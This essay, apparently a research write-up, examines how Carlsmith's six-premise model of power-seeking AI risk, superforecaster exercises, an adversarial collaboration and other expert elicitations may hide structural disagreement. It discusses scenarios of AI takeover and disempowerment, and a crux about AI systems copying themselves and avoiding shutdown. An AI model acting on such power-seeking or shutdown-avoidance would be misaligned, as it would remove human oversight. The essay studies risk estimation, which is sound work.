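Nine of the twelve filled in every cell, including some with serious doubts about the structure. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and strategic awareness, but he gave a 75% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070. The software engineer wanted a simpler, less precise argument but still gave six probabilities. Nanda thought early, smaller failures should be a separate variable, but there was no cell for one, so he had to include his view of them in his numbers for the existing premises.

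The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's probabilities before they gave theirs. Aschenbrenner's numbers for premises 2, 3 and 4 are the same as Carlsmith's, and four reviewers gave premise 2 his 80%. They may have agreed with him, but a reviewer with no strong view on a premise could easily leave the author's number in place. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who liked the report, avoided this by entering his numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he got an overall probability of 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had been too low on premise 4.

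### Answers to a different question

Garfinkel gave an estimate for every premise of a model that he had partly rewritten. In his summary of the argument, he warned that he was modestly redefining some terms, so that Carlsmith could see where their interpretations differed. He proposed defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that this includes systems that can write a plan but do not pursue objectives of their own, which he wanted to exclude. It also leaves out systems that would be formidable by today's standards but face people who have improved their defences, which he wanted to keep. Garfinkel gave premise 1 a probability of 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, and the difference in definitions could explain some of the gap.

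Garfinkel also found it hard to put a probability on the outcome. He couldn't picture what the world would be like after permanent disempowerment, how the AI systems would exert power, or how the world would get there. He asked whether humanity has been disempowered in the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith said it depends on whether the copies count as human and how far people intended the handover, and he called a gradual handover through voluntary trade something of an edge case. Garfinkel still gave 30% for premise 5 and 75% for premise 6.

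Garfinkel was open about all this in his review. But his row in the spreadsheet would look the same if he had changed the definitions silently, and people calculate averages from the spreadsheet.

Soares's numbers are for the three-premise version of the argument, but the spreadsheet has six columns. His 95% for alignment being hard therefore appears beside other people's answers to premise 3, although his is conditional only on premise 1 and theirs are also conditional on premise 2. His other 95% covers all the later premises. Carlsmith acknowledged in a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that using fewer premises does not account for catastrophes in which some of the premises are false.

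Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, answered Carlsmith's questions as written but did not accept the result. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. One of his objections was the multiple-stage fallacy, so he presumably trusted his overall judgement more than the multiplication. A modeller who recalculated every total from the premises would lower his estimate by 21 percentage points.

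### The blanks

Two reviewers left a cell blank, and the spreadsheet does not record why. Wallace gave no probability for premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, which matches his stated 2%, so leaving the cell blank had the same effect as entering 100%. He may have thought the premise was obviously true, or that it was a question of ethics that a forecast can't answer. Neither reason would mean that he rejected the model's structure.

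The computer scientist left out premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment. This reviewer was hesitant about the definition of APS systems, which would be a good reason to skip the premise. But it would be an equally good reason to skip premise 1, which the reviewer put at over 99% (or possibly over 0.99%, since the review is ambiguous). The omission hardly affects the total, because the very low answers to premises 5 and 6 already put it under 0.001%. The answer to premise 6 is a bigger problem. The spreadsheet marks it as a possible misreading, since it implies that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would almost certainly not be a catastrophe. If the computer scientist had meant 95%, the other answers would allow a total of up to about 0.5%, 500 times higher.

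Martin, Chrisman and Englander include the reviewers' numbers in their interactive model but show "Null" instead of a total for a few reviewers, who they say were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's decomposition. That fairly describes Soares, but probably not Wallace. Several reviewers who doubted the decomposition, such as Garfinkel and Thorstad, filled in every cell and so are not counted as reluctant.

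### Medians of the people who answered

A median that skips the blanks can be biased in either direction, since pessimists and skeptics both have reasons not to answer.

Leaving out the reviewers who didn't fill in every cell changes the median. The nine who filled in every cell gave totals of 0.00002%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30% and 65%, with a median of 3.5%. The other three gave totals of over 77%, 2% and under 0.001%. Including them lowers the median to 2.75%, halfway between the two middle totals of 2% and 3.5%.

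So leaving out three people changed the median by less than a point, but only because their views differed. If all three had agreed with Soares, the median of the twelve would be 10.5%, and if all three had agreed with the computer scientist, it would be 1.25%. Someone with only the nine complete rows could not tell which case was real. The economist's unpublished total matters less, because the median of all thirteen would lie between 2% and 3.5% whatever it was. Nobody can make the same calculation for people who decline an invitation to fill in a model, because they leave no row.

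Martin, Chrisman and Englander published two other summaries of the reviews in one article, and the summaries seem to contradict each other. The first gives 9.15% as the reviewers' median. The second is a distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers, which implies a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%.

The 9.15% seems to come from multiplying the median answers to the six premises. For the nine complete rows, the medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, and their product is 9.6%. Replacing Levinstein, whose review Carlsmith added only in July 2023, with Wallace and his five answers gives 9.2%. Either way, the result is well above the median of the totals, because most of the low totals come from one or two very low answers, and these fall on different premises. The software engineer is low on premise 4, Garfinkel on premise 3 and Aschenbrenner on premises 1 and 5.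 The median for each premise doesn't depend on how low these answers are, so the product is the total for a hypothetical reviewer with a middling view of every premise.

The fitted distribution has the opposite problem. Martin, Chrisman and Englander gave each median a spread as wide as the disagreement among the reviewers, then drew a value for each premise independently, which lowers the median of the product. Half of the simulated experts put the risk below 1%, compared with only four of the twelve reviewers, and about 5% put it above 27%, compared with three of the twelve. As in Froolow's simulation, independent draws seldom produce anyone as consistently pessimistic as Kokotajlo.

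| Summary of the reviews | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the distribution fitted by Martin, Chrisman and Englander | below 1% |
| Median of the twelve stated totals | 2.75% |
| Product of the premise medians, as they give it | 9.15% |
| Mean of the twelve stated totals | 16.8% |

Of the first three figures, only the median of the stated totals describes what a reviewer in the middle of the group believed. The mean is much higher because Kokotajlo's and Soares's totals make up most of it.

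### The superforecasters

Carlsmith described Good Judgment's exercise, which Open Philanthropy funded, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Ten of the 21 superforecasters counted as AI experts. In September 2022 each wrote a review and gave probabilities independently. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another, and some other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

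| | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Premise 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Premise 3 | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Premise 5 | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Premise 6 | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Between the two rounds their stated total more than tripled, which suggests the discussion made them more worried, but the product of their medians fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, which suggests the opposite (see the two bottom rows). Part of this discrepancy may arise because the median answers to different questions can belong to different people, and because the group had grown.

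Good Judgment had added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, on whether the superforecasters' direct estimate of catastrophe differed significantly from the product of their premise probabilities, and in which direction. In the September spreadsheet, two of the AI experts have totals far above their products. One stated 5%, but their premise probabilities multiply to 0.007%. The other stated 15%, but theirs multiply to 0.4%. Both totals equal the number the expert gave for premise 5. Perhaps they gave their overall probability of disempowerment there, without assuming the earlier premises were true, in which case multiplying would count those premises twice. Readers can't check this for the expert who stated 5%, who was among four who declined to publish their reviews.

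People also seem to have interpreted premise 6 differently. In September, nine superforecasters gave it 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less (counting one who wrote "<.5% or 5%"), and only four were in between. The first group probably answered the question as Carlsmith meant it, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. Some of the second group may have thought that humans could live well without power, but an answer of 0.1% looks more like an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. The September median of 76.5% falls between the two groups and represents hardly anyone's view. Carlsmith considers the premise largely a matter of ethics and was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Replacing their May median of 40% with his 95% would raise the product of the May medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

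Carlsmith had to repair some of the data. One non-expert had declined to answer premise 3 and had given only vague answers, such as "Less than .5%", to some other questions. The data that Good Judgment first sent him listed all of these as 0.01%, which turned the refusal into near-certainty that premise 3 was false. He restored the original wording after reading the review. One of the AI experts had answered every question twice, under two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith averaged each pair because the double entries were distorting the spreadsheet's median. The averages hide the effect of the definition, though a note in the spreadsheet explains them. Other forecasters may also have applied their own definitions without saying so.

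Good Judgment also asked about AI risk without using the premises. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. They put AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies a risk of at least 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's premises. Either the later deadline or routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude could explain the whole difference. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two forecasts are compatible because the definitions set different thresholds, but he was not sure that this justified so large a gap.

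### Scenarios that do not fit the steps

One of the builders of the interactive model took a different approach in a 2023 workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The notes contain no probabilities from the participants. They talked through ways AI might take over and compared these with Carlsmith's steps.

The participants found $1 trillion of damage an unnatural intermediate stage. In some of their scenarios, people hand power to a system that seems aligned, and it gains resources legally. In others, a takeover is quick, or works silently through manipulation and economic pressure. A quiet takeover might do little measurable damage until it is complete. Someone who thinks this is the most likely kind would have to give premise 4 a low probability or interpret "damage" loosely enough to include it. The participants also wondered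 whether money people spend defending themselves should count towards the $1 trillion.

They had more trouble with premise 3. They took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They thought this reading was the best way to make the argument valid, but it also allows for aligned systems. An expert who reaches premise 4 therefore has to average over very different worlds. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes each world is equally likely given premises 1 to 3.

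| World | Chance of $1 trillion of damage | Chance of disempowerment after that damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems already help with defence | 10% | 5% |
| Early failures have led to a strong response | 20% | 10% |
| A misaligned system improves too fast for any response | 95% | 90% |
| Progress is slow, but every system is misaligned | 80% | 50% |

The right answer to premise 4 is the average of the first column, 51%. The right answer to premise 5 is 62%, the average of the second column weighted by how likely each world is once the damage has happened. If it has happened, the world is probably one of the two dangerous ones. An expert who used the unweighted average, 39%, would underestimate the chance of disempowerment by more than a third. Experts must do this reweighting in their heads, for worlds that the premises don't mention.

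Several participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that people build misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would affect deployment decisions. They thought "advanced capabilities" was too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda.

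The order in which AI systems gain these properties could also matter. If strategic awareness comes before advanced planning, AI systems might try to manipulate people clumsily enough to be caught, which would give a useful warning. If advanced capabilities come first, a system with little understanding of its own position could still take a single very dangerous action, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon. Carlsmith's definition requires all three properties at once, so an expert who expects the second sequence cannot enter that risk under any of the model's premises.

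## Whether a fixed structure hides the disagreement

If a form has no place for some route to catastrophe, an expert might allow for it by raising one of the other numbers, or might stop thinking about it. Psychologists have studied which of these people do, but for cars rather than AI.

### The car that would not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed at least a minute by a starting failure, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably didn't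 cover everything.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
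| What "all other problems" should have received | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39% of the failures. If the students with the first short tree had kept those causes in mind, they would have added 39 points to "all other problems". They added about six and gave nearly all the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students with the second short tree added about 15 points to "all other problems", when they should have added 53.

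The researchers repeated the test on professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree assigned 6% to other problems, and the 16 who saw the first short tree assigned 21.5%. Fully accounting for the missing branches would have raised the figure to 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, since they moved about 40% of the missing share to other problems and the students moved only 16%, but the groups were small.

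In a second study, people also judged how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. Those who saw a short tree gave a lower probability. This result is more worrying for a model of catastrophe, because a missing branch lowered the total as well as distorting the shares.

People give a category a higher probability when its contents are spelled out, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In a study of why a car might not start, the starting system, ignition, mischief and everything else totaled 46.8% when listed separately and 14% when combined into one line. An expert would probably give "AI catastrophe by any other route" a lower probability than the total they would reach by estimating misuse, accidental release and gradual disempowerment separately.

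The higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The experiment didn't measure why cars fail to start, so the results show that people answer two versions of a question inconsistently, but not which answer is wrong. A long list of named disasters could make each one seem likelier than it is, as critics of disjunctive arguments complain.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the effect. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a fault belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes (credibility). If experts forget causes, a modeller can ask them to list their own before showing them the form. If the branches are ambiguous, the modeller needs better definitions. A student who trusts the tree is arguably not making a mistake, since a competent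 mechanic would presumably have a reason for leaving out an ignition branch.

The people who draw the trees also miss ways a system can fail. Slovic and colleagues mention the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

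The comparison with AI is imperfect. The students' answers had to add up to 100, and the branches of the car tree are alternatives, unlike Carlsmith's six premises. The experiment is therefore evidence about missing routes to catastrophe, not missing steps. Its results suggest that allowances for other routes, such as Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two, tend to be too small. Carlsmith's reviewers had thought about AI risk for much longer than the students had thought about cars, so they are more like the mechanics, who still moved less than half of what they should have.

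Slovic and colleagues report group averages, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a short tree hides disagreement. But suppose one driver thinks most starting failures come from the ignition and another blames the fuel system. With the full tree, their answers would differ sharply. With a tree that has no ignition branch, the first driver can count ignition failures only under "all other problems", a branch the students mostly neglected.

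### Agreement on the way to catastrophe

A form can also hide a dispute when its questions cover steps on which both sides agree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters worked together and had incentives to persuade each other, but neither group moved the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%.

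Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both forecasts were too late, since AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Such milestones would have made poor steps for a risk model. The two groups would have entered similar numbers for each and still ended up more than fivefold apart on catastrophe, because they disagreed about what the milestones would lead to.

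### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most of them were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by people close to it.

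The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's case for taking AI risk seriously and put questions to AI risk specialists. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end of the project, the skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three would probably have changed their minds without the project.

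Lack of understanding explains little of the remaining gap. By the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments about as well as the other group could. The skeptics knew about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and the concerned participants knew that killing everyone is hard and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical.

The two groups' understanding of each other had one gap. The concerned group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the list left this argument out. The concerned group's account of the skeptics, by contrast, began with the skeptics' parallel claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong. This suggests that the skeptics had absorbed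 the concerned group's reasons for high estimates better than its objection to the structure. The evidence is thin, because the report illustrates the missing argument with a remark from a single participant.

#### Questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. The researchers wanted cruxes that would be answered by 2030. From about 250 ideas they chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, and used it to work out how far the answer should narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

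One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or another organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The table shows how two participants answered. Riley and Flint are the report's aliases for them.

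| | Riley (concerned) | Flint (skeptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 55% | 1% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 30% | 1.1% | 28.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 35% | 1.3% | 33.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 23.9% | 1.1% | 22.8 |

Flint is almost certain that AI systems will not have these abilities, and so should expect the gap to shrink as Riley becomes less worried. Riley thinks they are slightly more likely than not to have them, and should expect the gap to stay about the same. They disagree sharply on this question, but settling it would leave most of their disagreement about catastrophe in place. A model that includes the question as a step would show a real difference between them, which readers could easily mistake for the main one.

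No crux did better partly because someone's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a one in ten chance to seeing evidence that would take them to 1%. The questions also had to have answers by 2030, which leaves 70 years of possible developments before the 2100 deadline. And the researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might move them much further than any single one.

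The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one group's doubts might therefore leave most of the other group's doubts unresolved.

#### Arrows that point both ways

Some participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Those estimates alone look like a parametric disagreement. But ten participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it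 would make no difference. Some thought it would be a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

Both camps were divided on whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Five concerned participants thought it would raise the risk and six thought it would lower it. Among the skeptics, five thought it would raise the risk, two thought it would lower it, and the rest saw no effect. A form with a box for the chance of explosive growth and an arrow from that box to catastrophe would misrepresent the views of about half of the people filling it in, whichever sign the modeller gave the arrow.

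Another question was about two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people before 2030. One concerned participant put the chance of extinction at 90% if this happened, and another put the chance of catastrophe at 6%. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group treated such events as one of the most alarming signs they considered. After about an hour's thought, the median member treated them as reassuring, presumably because the deaths might frighten governments into acting. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that they were measuring many views about AI risk, not two.

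#### The deadline and the outcome

The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's disempowerment, because it excludes a world in which AI systems rule over billions of living people. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that some of the risk they had in mind was of a takeover that would not meet this definition.

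At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10 because of AI.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

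The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

A fixed structure made the two groups look further apart here than they did on the broader question. Their final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 with one deadline and one narrow outcome, but by a factor of 1.3 with a longer period and more outcomes. The similar totals on the broader question partly hid disagreement about specific outcomes. The skeptics were slightly more worried than the concerned participants about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse, but far less worried about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.02% against 12%. The skeptics also put the chance of AI killing more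 than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, while the concerned participants put it at 32%, so the original gap was not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The two groups agreed most strikingly on whether people would develop "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned participants at 88%. A model of successive steps would show almost no disagreement at this step, even though many skeptics pictured AI that still needed people for a long tail of important tasks, lacked the robots to do much in the physical world, or remained a tool. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI and not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned participants' median estimate of when AI would replace humans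 as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

#### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the remaining disagreement to general views about how the world works. The skeptics tended to think that large changes take a long time and that reality rarely follows a theory. The concerned participants started from the fact that large mammals often died out when humans arrived on a continent, and asked why the arrival of something more intelligent than humans would go better. Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside it.

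One concerned participant described two styles of reasoning: "default-success", in which humanity is fine unless several things go wrong, and "default-failure", in which it is lost unless several things go right. Three skeptics named this, or something close to it, as their main disagreement with the other side. This is the dispute between conjunctive and disjunctive models, and the participants reached it on their own after weeks of arguing about AI.

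The participants' trust in one another also depended on their group. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, the second most informative question was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but that question had no information value for the median skeptic. A modeller can't easily represent this difference as a step in a chain, because it concerns whose reasoning each group treats as evidence.

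These observations about worldview are the project's least certain findings. The researchers drew them from forum posts, calls and a final survey, and did not set out to measure worldview. They had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how common either starting point is among experts in general.

### What a wider group of experts believes

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two thirds of them academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw future AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others were overstating the risks. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an uncontrollable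 agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

This is Garfinkel's disagreement with Carlsmith over "objectives", spread across a larger group, and a low number for power-seeking would not reveal it. Agreement with general statements can also mean little. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

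Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. About 63% of the experts surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (The abstract's figure, that only 21% had heard of it at all, is inconsistent with the table of results.) So some experts may give a low estimate because they have rejected an argument, and others because they have never encountered it.

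Explaining the argument may not close the gap. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the case and could restate it, but they hardly changed their views. Field's respondents may differ from them, but his survey can't show whether ignorance makes people unconcerned or whether unconcerned people see no reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and no more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme.

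### Arguments without a form

People who argue in their own words may bring up disagreements that a form leaves out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled each one as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They also filled in premises the guest had left unstated.

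The models then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all, and judged that 82% had contradictory conclusions. For each of these pairs, they listed the points on which the two speakers made incompatible claims. They marked a point as a root disagreement if settling the others would not resolve it.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
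|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what will happen and how the world works, and much less about present facts or what is desirable. They note that the adversarial collaboration suggested the same.

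A dispute over a forecast is usually parametric, but a causal dispute can be parametric or structural. Two people may agree that misalignment leads to power-seeking but disagree about how often, or one of them may deny that there is any link. The study gives both cases the same label, so its 40% is an upper limit, and probably a loose one, on how much of the dispute concerns missing or extra arrows. Koçak and colleagues also catalogued 70 different mechanisms across the two sides' arguments, which is a lot to fit into six premises and another sign that structure matters.

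A comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, found seven points of disagreement. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modify themselves, and thinks an existential failure allows no second chance. Three of the seven were root disagreements, and one of these, whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, accounted for the other four. In Carlsmith's form, the two men would probably give different numbers for several of the six premises. A reader would see several disagreements, but the main one is about speed, which is not a premise.

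The study's small share of disagreements over definitions is much less reliable than its large share over causal claims. Because the models looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition, they might not have counted two guests who meant different things by superintelligence as disagreeing. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not the comparison between arguments.

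### Telling the two apart

The argument for a fixed model is that it makes people show where they disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel gave almost the same total for Carlsmith's argument, 0.5% and 0.4%, but the totals hid a difference in their reasons. Aschenbrenner's lowest number was 20% for premise 5, on whether the damage would grow into disempowerment, while Garfinkel's was 15% for premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment. The superforecasters' optimism likewise showed up only in the last three premises. General optimism would have lowered all six numbers, so the form revealed a more specific belief that people would contain AI systems that misbehaved.

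The form is less useful for locating a disagreement when two people differ a little on every premise. David Thorstad's answers are 750 times lower than Daniel Kokotajlo's on premise 3 and 190 times lower on premise 5, but at most about five times lower on any other, so it is fair to say that they disagree mainly about those two premises. Garfinkel's answers are lower than Kokotajlo's on all six premises, but never by more than a factor of five. Replacing any one of Garfinkel's answers with Kokotajlo's would leave Garfinkel's total at 2% or less.

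Garfinkel's pattern could come from six separate disagreements, from his changes to the definitions, or from a single disagreement that the form has no place for, such as a belief that institutions usually notice problems in time. Someone who treats success as the default would also tend to give lower estimates at every step. A modeller could distinguish between these explanations by asking each person to suppose that one premise had turned out true and then revise the other estimates. If a single belief lay behind all six, the others should rise sharply.

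How people say they would revise their forecasts is only a rough guide to how they do revise them. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several of them later lowered their forecasts because of policymakers' attention to AI.

Another possible test is to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of their premises. If the structure suits everyone, the differences should be small and go in both directions. If it leaves out something that pessimists believe, their overall estimates should be higher than their products, and the skeptics' should not. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was higher, at 65% against a product of 44%. But the other eight reviewers who filled in every cell gave totals that match their products, apart from rounding. They had evidently multiplied their own numbers, so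 their totals can't show whether the structure leaves something out. For the test to work, people need to give their overall estimates before they see the premises.

A modeller could also repeat the car experiment with AI. Half of a group of experts, chosen at random, would get Carlsmith's premises and one line for catastrophe by any other route. The other half would get the same premises with the other routes listed by name. The second half would probably report more risk, because of the unpacking effect, but that alone would show only that the short form gives low totals. If the totals rose by about the same proportion for everyone, the short form would have understated the experts' estimates but not their disagreement. If some experts' totals hardly changed and others' rose several times over, the short form would have hidden disagreement between experts who gave similar totals on it.

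## Asking experts for the structure as well as the numbers

A modeller could ask experts which events matter and how they connect before asking for any probabilities. Few models of AI risk are built this way. Giving half of a group a longer list of routes to catastrophe would show whether Carlsmith's form makes their estimates too low, but the modeller would still have written both lists.

### Who draws the model now

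The most detailed expert-filled models of AI risk so far concern cyberattacks. In 2025 a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI published a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and nine models built with it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The modellers set nearly all of the structure. They sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, which gave 560 combinations, and cut these to nine scenarios with advice from four cybersecurity experts. In one scenario, a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom.

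The modellers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. They generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the whole attack, and joined these tactics with an AND gate. They therefore left out partial success and tactics that merely help an attacker.

Other experts then supplied numbers. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part filled in only the ransomware model. It has ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each tactic, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts did this twice, with an online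 discussion in between. The team says one model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

Because this was too slow to repeat for every scenario, the team also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers. For the ransomware model, the simulated experts expected AI to add much less risk than the human experts did, in some cases less than a tenth as much.

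The nine experts could explain their numbers and argue about them, but they could not add or remove a tactic at any stage. One expert gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability. The modellers note this as odd, because the other experts expected more capable AI to help attackers more. But an expert who thought AI ability had no effect on that factor would also give identical estimates. In a Bayesian network, that belief amounts to deleting an arrow, and the form had no other way to express it.

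The team tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is good evidence that reviewers catch bad numbers. The team did not test whether the reviewer would notice a missing step, and the experiment with car mechanics suggests that many reviewers would not.

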